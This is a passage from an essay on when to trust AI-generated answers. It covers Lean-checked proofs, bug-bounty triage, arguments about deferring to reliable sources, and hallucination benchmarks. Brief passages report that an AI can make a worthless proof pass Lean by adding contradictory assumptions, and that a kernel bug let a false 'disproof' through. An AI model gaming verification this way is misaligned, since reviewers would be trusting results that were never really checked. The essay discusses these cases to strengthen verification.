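If I tell you that I have a seashell in my pocket, you have only my word for it. If I take it out, you can see it for yourself, and my honesty no longer matters. Sperber and colleagues, who discuss this example, think that the speaker in Grice's remark about proofs both tells and shows. She tells you the premises, but she shows you that the conclusion follows from them, and a chatbot's argument can show you that just as well.

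Judging a claim true or false by how someone came to it is called the genetic fallacy ("genetic" as in genesis). In a common example, the German chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but chemists tested the structure against benzene's behavior, and it passed. Rejecting a sound proof because a chatbot wrote it is the same mistake as rejecting the ring structure because it came from a daydream.

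Reasonable doubt about a source can easily be mistaken for this fallacy. Suppose the patient believes her drugs are safe together only because the chatbot said so, and then learns that the chatbot is often wrong about drug interactions. She is right to stop believing the claim, because she has lost her only reason for it. She would commit the fallacy if she concluded that the drugs must be dangerous together, or if she ignored a good argument from the chatbot that she could follow. Arguments and evidence are worth considering whoever offers them, but when a claim comes with neither, there is little to judge it by except its source.

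Once a reader knows that a proof is valid, learning who wrote it doesn't change how likely the conclusion is to be true. But if she has only the conclusion, knowing the author may change that probability a great deal.

Defenders of content evaluation can also point out that people are poor judges of sources. Matching trust to the speaker, the topic and the occasion takes effort, so people often fall back on general impressions. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, Willis and Todorov asked people to rate strangers' trustworthiness from photographs. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made with no time limit (1 would be perfect agreement). People are also bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training and even when the liars are three years old. These findings are a good reason not to rely on impressions of a source,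 but they are no objection to relying on a source's tested error rate, which doesn't depend on such impressions.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the field best suited to judging claims by content, but even there the checking can be slow. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The British mathematician Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

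A proof assistant is software that checks mathematical proofs. In Lean, which most of the recent AI projects use, mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as a kind of program. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a small program that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in the opposite order. Lean checks that the result is a proof of "B and A", as the theorem requires. Long proofs work the same way, with many more steps.

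Writing all those steps by hand is tedious, so people use commands called tactics, which search for them. The result then goes to a small program called the kernel, which only checks proofs, according to the Lean manual. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but a sound kernel will reject any invalid proof the tactic produces. The same is true of an AI that writes the proof, so readers don't have to trust the AI.

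In August 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days, largely on their own, and produced about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem.

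Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes one of the agents' mistakes. On the last day, an agent reviewed and approved a lemma, or intermediate result, that was false. Another agent discovered this by working out a case that the reviewer had only argued about. The theorem was not at risk, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, but the agents might have wasted hours trying to write one.

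Afterwards, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from the source code into a single project. The build would have failed if any step had been missing or had relied on an extra assumption. They then ran two tools written by other people. One confirmed that the theorem was the intended one, and the other, an independently written kernel, accepted every step. None of these checks depended on whether Claude was honest or good at mathematics.

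The company Axiom Math did something similar for a much longer proof. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

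The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but in 34 places the agents had to depart from the published record in a noteworthy way. The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the new proof takes a different route.

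This is a difficult case for anyone who would judge proofs by their origin. The published proof had about the best credentials mathematics can offer, with expert authors, specialist journals and a Fields Medal for one of the main contributors. A reader who preferred it to the AI agents' version for those reasons would have chosen the wrong argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem itself is still true, which suggests that the experts' sense of what was true was more reliable than their written proof.

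### What a reader still has to trust

Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He writes a line of Lean stating that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

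This slip would do no harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that made a statement too easy to prove would be worse. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, warned that an AI can make a proof look believable by putting inconsistent variables before the theorem. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would correctly accept the proof even though it was worthless. He added that such tricks had been rare so far.

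Checking the statement can be a lot of work. To know exactly what Axiom's agents proved, a reader would have to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no general family. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it. This makes sense, since a definition that picked out the wrong group would probably leave a real one off the list and make the theorem false. But a definition that was too broad might make the theorem easier to prove, so somebody should still read those lines.

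Readers can also overestimate what Lean has checked. OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical results included Lean code for 290 theorems, but Buzzard found that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

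The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted because of a kernel bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account that they had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the bug. An independent kernel did not have this bug, but Lean (2026) warns in its release notes that a malicious proof could have exploited a separate bug in that kernel at the same time. The developers then had AI attack the kernel, and by September they had fixed three more such bugs, according to later release notes (Lean, 2026).

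The Lean manual recommends stricter checks for proofs that deserve more suspicion:

- In everyday use, two blue ticks beside a theorem show that the kernel has accepted its proof. The ticks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier one that nobody has finished proving.
- A command that lists every assumption behind a theorem exposes such gaps.
- A separate program can run the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches code that slipped a theorem in without a check.
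- For proofs that might be malicious, someone trustworthy writes the statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator builds the submitted proof where it can do no damage, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and can run it through several kernels.

The manual counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. So even here the origin of a proof matters, but only for deciding how strictly to check it, since a proof that passes the strictest check is as good as any other.

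After that check, the reader still has to trust Lean's logic, the checking tools and whoever wrote the statement. This is much less than trusting whoever wrote 13 million lines, and because every proof relies on the same few tools, many people have a reason to look for faults in them.

### Claims that carry no proof with them

Most claims are not like theorems. If a neighbour says that the pharmacy closed early yesterday, there is no argument to assess, and the sentence would read the same if it were false. A listener can ask whether it is plausible, but many false claims are plausible.

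Science also depends on particular facts of this kind. The chatbot's answer might rest on a trial in which researchers gave both drugs to volunteers and measured the levels in their blood. With some help, the patient could follow the reasoning from the measurements to the conclusion, but she could not tell by reading whether anyone had taken the measurements, because an invented table can contain the same numbers as a real one. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true.

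A strict believer in content evaluation could tell a reader who lacks independent evidence for a claim to suspend judgment until she has some. But that evidence would nearly always be somebody else's word, so she would have to suspend judgment about it too. If she followed Locke's standard consistently, she could believe very little about medicine, history or the news. The view is much more plausible as advice to check whatever one can with reasonable effort.

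That price depends on the kind of claim. From cheapest to most expensive, the order is roughly this:

1. *Mathematics*, if the proof is in a form that a computer can check. The computer does nearly all the work, although a clean build of the Fermat proof takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a bigger one. A proof in ordinary prose can cost experts months, so this ranking depends on someone having translated it.
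2. *Code.* Running a program on an example takes seconds, and a report that it crashes is easy to confirm if the report includes the input that crashes it. To show that a program never fails is much harder, because tests cover only the cases that someone thought to try.
3. *Cited facts.* A reader can usually find out in minutes whether a source exists and says what the chatbot claims. The lawyers who submitted ChatGPT's invented cases could have discovered the problem by looking them up. Whether the source is right is a further question and may cost far more.
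4. *Forecasts.* Nobody can check a forecast directly before the date arrives. Even then, one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. It takes many forecasts from the same source to find out whether it rains on about 70% of such days, and by then one is measuring a track record.
5. *Eyewitness reports.* The event is over, and there may have been no other witness. A court or a newspaper can spend weeks looking for corroboration and find nothing either way.

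The patient's question is among the cited facts, since a pharmacist can look up the pair in a reference book. Further down the list, a reader who refuses to consider the source has less and less evidence to judge by. How well people carry out even the practical checks depends on their skill as well as their time.

### Deciding what is worth checking

Someone who receives more claims than she can check needs a way to choose which to check. This problem is older than AI. A prize of 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1908, drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, according to Anthropic.

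A simple rule is to check a submission only if its chance of being valid, times its value if it is valid, is greater than the effort of checking it (*p* × *V* > *C*). Suppose a valid submission to a software project saves the maintainers 20 hours of work, and a check takes them 2 hours. A submission is then worth checking only if its chance of being valid is above 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. If 5% of AI submissions are valid, each 2-hour check saves 1 hour of work on average. If 25% are valid, it saves 5 hours.

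| For every 100 AI submissions | 5% valid | 25% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent if the maintainers check them all | 200 | 200 |
| Hours that the valid ones save | 100 | 500 |
| Net result of checking them all | 100 hours lost | 300 hours gained |
| Good submissions lost if the maintainers reject them all | 5 | 25 |

At 5%, then, maintainers who reject everything written by AI save 100 hours, and at 25% they lose 300. In either case they don't commit the genetic fallacy, because they are deciding how to spend their time, not concluding that the submissions they leave unread are wrong.

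A quick test of content can often remove many of the invalid submissions, but the rule allows only for a full check or no check. Suppose that a six-minute test, such as trying to reproduce a reported crash, keeps every valid submission and eliminates four-fifths of the invalid ones. In the 5% case, the maintainers spend 10 hours on the test and another 48 hours checking the 5 valid and 19 invalid submissions that remain. They spend 58 hours to save 100, so they come out 42 hours ahead, which is better than rejecting everything unread. A quick first test can therefore make submissions from a poor source worth looking at.

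Maintainers who screen by origin and reject all AI submissions also never find out that the valid share has risen from 5% to 25%. They could find out by checking a random sample now and then. Checking 20 submissions would take 40 hours and turn up about one valid submission at the old rate or about five at the new one.

The patient can use a version of the same rule. She already has an answer she could act on, so she should check it if the chance that it is wrong, times the harm a wrong answer would do, exceeds the time and trouble of checking. If such answers are right 98% of the time and a call to the pharmacist takes 10 minutes, the call is worth making whenever a mistake would cause her more than 500 minutes of trouble. A dangerous drug interaction easily could. She could reasonably skip the call if the question is which of her pills is easier to swallow.

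### How three projects handle AI submissions

Lean's users have a policy that screens by content. People regularly announce that they have proved a famous conjecture, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives them five questions to answer first:

- Is the code in a properly organised repository?
- Does it compile?
- Does the build include the file with the main theorem?
- Does the proof use only Lean's standard axioms?
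- Does it prove what its author claims?

None of these questions concerns who or what wrote the proof. The author can answer most of them by running a command, so the policy moves much of the work of checking from the reader to the person making the claim. Rute wrote that many proofs by cranks and AI systems don't compile, so the second question alone rules out many of them. Only the last question regularly needs an expert.

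Contributors to Mathlib must provide more than a correct proof. According to an assessment by Claude that Anthropic published, they must disclose their use of language models, and the contribution page includes the instruction that "it is essential that you understand all the content written by an AI". Philosophers who want someone to vouch for a claim would approve of this kind of screening, which requires an author who can answer for the work.

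Mathlib's rules would keep out the Fermat proof as it stands, although nobody doubts that it is correct, because no person understands all 13 million lines. The proof would also fail on content, because Mathlib is meant for general theorems that people can read and reuse. The agents proved only the special cases they needed, and about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file. These rules seem reasonable for a library that people have to maintain for decades, but they would be a poor way to find out whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Even with them, Mathlib had a queue of more than 2,600 proposed changes in mid-2026.

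The third project, curl, is a free program for transferring data over the internet, used by enormous numbers of devices. Its maintainers used to pay a bounty for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, recalls in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports became so frequent during 2025 and early 2026 that the project ended the bounty on 1 February. He did not ban AI-written reports, and according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a collection of quotations about the decision, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The maintainers went on judging reports by their content, and they made senders answerable for what they submitted, whatever tools they used, by warning that curl would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for "crap reports".

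The curl project briefly took reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, calls that a mistake, and in March curl returned to HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, still without rewards. By April, junk was no longer a problem, and reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's post, about 15–16% of reports were now real vulnerabilities, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. A ban on AI-written reports, which would have looked sensible in January, would by April have rejected almost every report, including nearly all the real vulnerabilities.

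It is hard to say how much the policy achieved. Ending the bounty probably discouraged people who were sending in rubbish for the money, but it can't explain why good reports became so much more common. Better AI tools are the likelier cause of that.

AI tools can still exaggerate. Stenberg went through 45 findings from one of them and confirmed 11% as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, worth fixing but no threat to security, and the change recommended in one finding would have introduced the flaw it was meant to prevent. All the findings came from the same tool, so nobody could have sorted them by source.

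Maintainers now receive too many reports that are worth reading. In a May post quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. The screening rule identifies which reports are worth checking, but maintainers still lack the time to check them all. A team that can check only ten of fifteen promising reports has to decide which to put first, and one of the easiest ways is to look at whose earlier reports turned out to be right.

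## The view that people should defer to a system with a better record than theirs

Curl's maintainers use track records to decide which reports to read first, but they still check each report before they believe it. Some philosophers think that a good enough record can also settle what to believe, and that proven reliability is the only kind of provenance that matters. On this view, if the chatbot answers questions about drug interactions correctly more often than the patient would, she should accept its answer and set her own opinion aside, even if nobody vouches for the answer and she doesn't follow the explanation.

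### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed this view for human authorities, including religious ones, by adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) summarizes the view and its central claim, the preemption thesis. According to this thesis, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for or against believing it, rather than adding to them. A source is an authority for someone who conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what it believes than by working the matter out herself.

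That condition does not require the source to be a person. Zagzebski says that a GPS system can be authoritative for her, though she agrees with a critic that trust between people adds something a navigation system lacks. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that even a strategy can count as an authority.

Preemption is supported mainly by the track-record argument, which Raz illustrated with advice about buying and selling shares. If an adviser picks shares better than you do, you will make less money by sometimes following your own judgment than by always following hers, even though mixing the two feels more responsible.

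The size of the cost is easy to work out. Suppose a system is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions about drug interactions and a person is right on 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is right 70% of the time whether or not the system is. Out of 1,000 questions, they would do this well:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 665 | 35 |
| Person wrong | 285 | 15 |

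They disagree on 320 questions, or 32%, and the system is right on 285 of those, or about 89%. If she always defers, she gets 950 answers right. If she overrides the system on a random half of their disagreements, she gets half of the 320 right, and her total falls to 825, or 82.5%.

When a pharmacist disagrees with the system, overriding it helps only if she is more likely than not to be right. If her errors are independent of the system's, she would have to be right more than 95% of the time on questions of that kind. She might manage this for a few drugs that she dispenses every day. If she overrides the system in 20 such cases and is right in 15, she gains 15 right answers and loses 5, so her total rises from 950 to 960 out of 1,000. Even perfect judgment about when to override could raise it only to 985.

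Assuming that their errors are independent is a simplification, but the conclusion barely depends on it. In the best case for the person, she gets all 50 of the system's mistakes right, and she is still right in only 50 of 350 disagreements. If they both tend to get hard questions wrong, which seems more likely, she would be right in fewer than 35 disagreements.

Arnon Keren, a philosopher who accepts preemption, objects to this argument for it because an investor can only sell or keep a share, while someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgment too, and that following it in this as well still gives the better record. She grants that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than gaining true ones should suspend judgment more often. In the example, accepting the system's verdict in a disagreement yields 285 true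 beliefs for every 35 false ones, so suspending judgment is better only if a false belief does more than about eight times as much harm as a true one does good. A patient about to take the pills could sensibly weigh errors that heavily, though it would be odd to do so in a pub quiz, so she should phone the pharmacist if she disagrees with the chatbot.

The table also shows a weakness in preemption. When the person and the system agree, they are right 665 times out of 680, or nearly 98%, but when they disagree, the system is right only 89% of the time. Someone who has replaced her own reasons with the system's verdict can be only 95% confident in either case. She reaches the verdicts she should, but her confidence is slightly too low when they agree and slightly too high when they disagree. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), thinks preemption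 gives especially bad results when the two already agree, since the person must then exchange her own reasons for the authority's word without changing her mind.

### How AI affects the objections to preemption

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, states a version of the thesis for machines, which he calls AI preemptionism. Under this view, a user should let the output of an "artificial epistemic authority" replace her own reasons for or against a claim. An artificial epistemic authority is an AI system that is demonstrably better placed than the user to get at the truth in some domain.

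Lange rejects this view but sees its appeal. In some narrow fields AI is already more accurate than human experts, it doesn't get tired, and it can improve faster than a person can. He adds that it works without social or economic pressures, though this is doubtful for a chatbot that a company builds to make money. He then argues that AI strengthens three familiar objections to preemption.

One objection is that this view leads to uncritical deference. An authority can miss something that the layperson knows. For example, the patient may have kidney disease and not have mentioned it. A pharmacist would probably ask, and if she didn't, the patient might notice that she hadn't. Lange worries that people who can't see how an AI reached its answer, but know how often it is right, will assume that it has already taken everything into account. This is a strong objection, because a track record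 can conceal the problem. If the testers used textbook questions that stated every relevant fact, the system's 95% score would be weak evidence of how well it answers patients who leave facts out.

Another risk is entrenchment. Jennifer Lackey, the critic of default trust, has argued that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities, because members who have replaced their own reasons with a leader's have little basis for noticing that the leader is wrong. Lange thinks AI could do this less visibly, by shaping what people see and by not showing the hesitation or incoherence that can expose a bad human authority. The lack of these signs is more typical of a system that returns only a score than of a chatbot, which may contradict itself or admit that it doesn't know. The best protection is a record of the system's performance compiled by someone outside its influence.

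The last objection is that people who defer lose their own grounds for belief. A doctor who adopts a diagnostic system's verdict without knowing which features of the case it weighed most heavily gives up her clinical reasoning and gets no other reasoning in return. A chatbot does give reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer. Even where this objection succeeds, it shows only that the doctor understands less. It doesn't show that she would make more correct diagnoses by deferring less, unless deferring gradually weakens her ability to catch the system's mistakes.

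### Four reasons to withhold deference

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is one reason among the user's others, though a weighty one. In practice, he says, a user should withhold or reconsider her deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
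- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

On this view, a patient should defer to a chatbot with a better record than hers unless she has a specific reason to hesitate. She would have one, for example, if testers tried the chatbot only on prescription drugs and she also takes a herbal remedy, or if her pharmacist disagrees with it.

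A preemptionist could accept most of this. The first three conditions all give the user grounds to doubt that the system is more reliable than she is on the question at hand, and if it isn't more reliable, it isn't an authority for her in Zagzebski's sense. Zagzebski allows such exceptions even for the Catholic Church, whose teaching authority her book defends. A member may conclude that the Church is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular doctrine, though doing so very often will weaken her belief that it is generally more reliable. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a version of the thesis that also permits disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases.

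The fourth condition is harder for a preemptionist, because the patient could act on it in two ways. She could tell the chatbot about her kidney disease and ask again, as Lange suggests. That is a new question, and a preemptionist can accept the new verdict as readily as the old one. Or the patient could decide for herself how much her kidney disease matters and weigh that against the original verdict. A preemptionist should object to this, since the system makes that kind of judgment better than the patient does.

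The condition is also easy to abuse. Almost anyone who disagrees with an expert can think of something the expert might have overlooked. If the person in the worked example uses this excuse in half of her disagreements, and chooses which ones no better than at random, she is back to 82.5%. The condition is useful only if it is limited to specific facts that the system didn't have.

With that restriction, the two views give nearly the same advice, because under Lange's rule the user either defers or holds back and never adjusts a verdict slightly. The views still differ when none of the four conditions holds. Preemptionists say that the user's own reasons then count for nothing, while believers in total evidence say that those reasons should still affect her confidence. The difference between 98% and 89% in the example favours total evidence.

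Lange thinks few current AI systems deserve deference, even on his terms. To deserve it, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice reasons to withhold deference. Medical imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical validation come close. General chatbots are further off because people use them for many tasks on which nobody has validated them.

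### Whether a machine can be an authority

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to treat AI as an authority at all. The dispute is partly about definitions. Lange distinguishes two kinds of account. On one, an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. On the other, which he calls functional and which includes Rico Hauswald's account, an authority only has to be better placed to provide reliable knowledge, and some AI systems seem to qualify. Lange finds it intuitive that AI already works as an authority, and he treats this as evidence against accounts that require beliefs and reasons, but that won't persuade anyone who lacks the intuition.

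Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that high predictive accuracy does not make a system an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which they think AI lacks. But a person who has properly mastered an AI system can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, a notice about the paper, says that AI alone can have only weak authority, in certain contexts. The proposal suits a radiologist who has worked with one imaging system for years, but it offers less to a patient, who brings almost no expertise to the partnership.

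Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, raise a different objection, that medicine looks for causes while AI offers statistically accurate correlations. Until medical practice finds a way to accommodate that difference, they would treat AI as a useful tool for doctors and leave the authority with medicine.

Boisseau (2026) argued against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also doubt that something must be either a scientific instrument or an expert, and suggest that AI may be a new kind of case that is both.

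Majszak and Sartori seem right about what is at stake. But the track-record argument doesn't depend on understanding. A system that understands nothing could still be right more often than the patient, and she would still lose accuracy by overriding it at random. Understanding matters mostly for untested questions, such as those about a new drug, where a pharmacologist could reason from how the drug works. The critics therefore give the patient a good reason to limit her deference to the kinds of question that people have tested, but not to refuse it altogether.

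### How a layperson can recognise a reliable source

All of this assumes that the patient can tell which source is better, although she can't judge the answers herself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a similar problem, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
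- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice often can't assess an expert's argument directly, but Goldman thinks she can learn something from how the expert argues. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce those too. Chatbots nearly always reply quickly and smoothly, so a quick, smooth reply from one is almost no evidence of expertise.

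According to Goldman, a second source's agreement adds evidence only if that source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. A source that merely repeats the first fails this test, and one that agrees only some of the time may fail it too. If a second chatbot has an 80% chance of agreeing with the first whether the first is right or wrong, its agreement gives the patient no new evidence. Its agreement would count if it drew on separate evidence, such as an interaction database, or if it checked the first chatbot's reasons and would have rejected bad ones.

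Laboratories, companies and academics test AI models all the time, but their appraisals carry over less well than human credentials. Goldman argues that if people have verified that certain experts are good, it is plausible that those experts' trainees will be good too. AI developers, however, change their models so often that a good appraisal of one version is not much evidence about the next.

On the effect of interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI company that reports its own model's accuracy has a similar interest. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate, a measure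 of how often it makes things up, as 4.2%, but by that evening gave it as 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. That may well be true, since the figure for the previous model also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. But a reader who saw only the final version would not have known that the figures had changed.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but to know how often an expert has been right, a novice seems to need the knowledge she lacks. His solution is that a layperson may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it at another. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Likewise, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can still tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Goldman adds that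 a right answer is more impressive when there were many possible ones, because it is much harder to pick the right medicine out of tens of thousands by luck than to guess the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Harm from drug interactions is rarely so easy to notice. A dangerous combination may harm only some of the people who take it, and they may blame their illness or their age. The patient therefore can't build a reliable record from her own experience or from other users' apparent satisfaction. If a chatbot gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and users notice only 10 of the mistakes, it will appear to be right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 95%.

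To establish a system's record reliably, someone has to sample its answers, whether or not anyone complained about them, and compare each one with the best available evidence. The sample also has to be large. If a system gets 98% of 1,000 answers right, its true rate is probably between 97% and 99%, but with the same score on only 50 answers, the true rate could easily be as low as 90%.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

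Even a carefully checked record can mislead if it mixes different kinds of question. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 questions in the worked example concern common drug combinations and 100 concern rare ones. If the system gets 882 of the common ones and 68 of the rare ones right, its overall accuracy is still 95%, but its accuracy is 98% on common combinations and only 68% on rare ones. Someone who is right 70% of the time on both kinds should defer to the system on common combinations but trust her own judgment on rare ones, where she is slightly more accurate.

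Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, stress that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case. Magnus, for example, found that ChatGPT could fail on an obscure topic close to one it handled well. Similarly, for human experts, *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* distinguishes the problem of recognising an expert from that of recognising which of the expert's judgments one should accept on authority.

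Phrasing can also matter. Lange cites research from 2023 in which language models' answers to multiple-choice questions varied with the order of the options. A record on neatly worded examination questions may therefore not apply to a patient who types half a sentence and misspells a drug's name.

Models also differ in what they do when they don't know the answer, and an accuracy figure hides this completely. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argued that most tests make matters worse. They reward right answers and do not penalise wrong ones, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to build a model that always guesses. The firm's own test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health and law. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports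 three measures:

- *Accuracy* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- *Hallucination rate* is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals to answer.
- *Net score* rewards correct answers and penalises incorrect ones, with no penalty for refusing. It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many incorrect answers as correct ones.

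The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to give the correct one. In November 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, which does not mean that 59% of all Astra's answers were false. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second in accuracy on the same test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In late October the hallucination rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Carbon at medium effort and its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, now have the lowest rates, at 4%.

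Suppose two models both answer 80% of questions correctly and never give partial answers, but one has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other a rate of 4%.

| Out of 1,000 questions | 59% rate | 4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 118 | 8 |
| Refusals to answer | 82 | 192 |
| Share of the answers given that are correct | 87% | 99% |

The patient has an answer on her screen, so she needs the last row. The two models have the same accuracy, but the first model's answers are wrong about one time in eight and the second's about one time in a hundred.

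A low hallucination rate is not enough, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The net score reflects both knowledge and guessing by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong, which is more than half of the 21% that were not correct. It leads because its accuracy is so high, even though it often guesses. The net score is too lenient for someone asking about dangerous drugs, because it lets one right answer cancel out one wrong one.

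These percentages don't measure error rates on everyday questions, because the current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on it than on the old one. The test also measures factual recall, and a chatbot that looks up the two drugs in a database may do better. Models don't seem to have memorised the published questions. When the firm compared 86 models on public and private questions, the average difference was only 0.2 points.

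The figures also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, on the older and easier set of questions, Artificial Analysis listed 57% as the highest accuracy and 17% as the lowest hallucination rate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, although its accuracy had risen only modestly. Anyone who relied on the earlier model's record would have badly misjudged how the new one responds when it lacks the answer. OpenAI's own announcement of the same model gave a rate of 2%, so a "hallucination rate" means little unless one knows the questions and the definition behind it.

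Karnatak and colleagues would ask for more than a low rate of guessing. They want a system to show when an answer is uncertain or outside its reliable scope, tell the user what to do about it, and keep doing so when she pushes for confirmation. If the patient asks about a rare pair of drugs, the most useful reply may be that the chatbot doesn't know and that she should call her pharmacist before taking them together.

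## The view that source and content should be weighed together

When the patient's faint memory of a warning on a leaflet conflicts with the chatbot's answer, it seems more sensible for her to weigh both her memory and the chatbot's record than to ignore either, since both are evidence about whether the drugs are safe together. A defender of preemption would tell her to ignore her memory if the chatbot has a better record than she has, while someone who judges claims only by their content would tell her to ignore the record. Lange's total evidence view requires weighing both. It doesn't include a rule for how much each piece of evidence should count, but probability theory does.

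### A model of a source that may be unreliable

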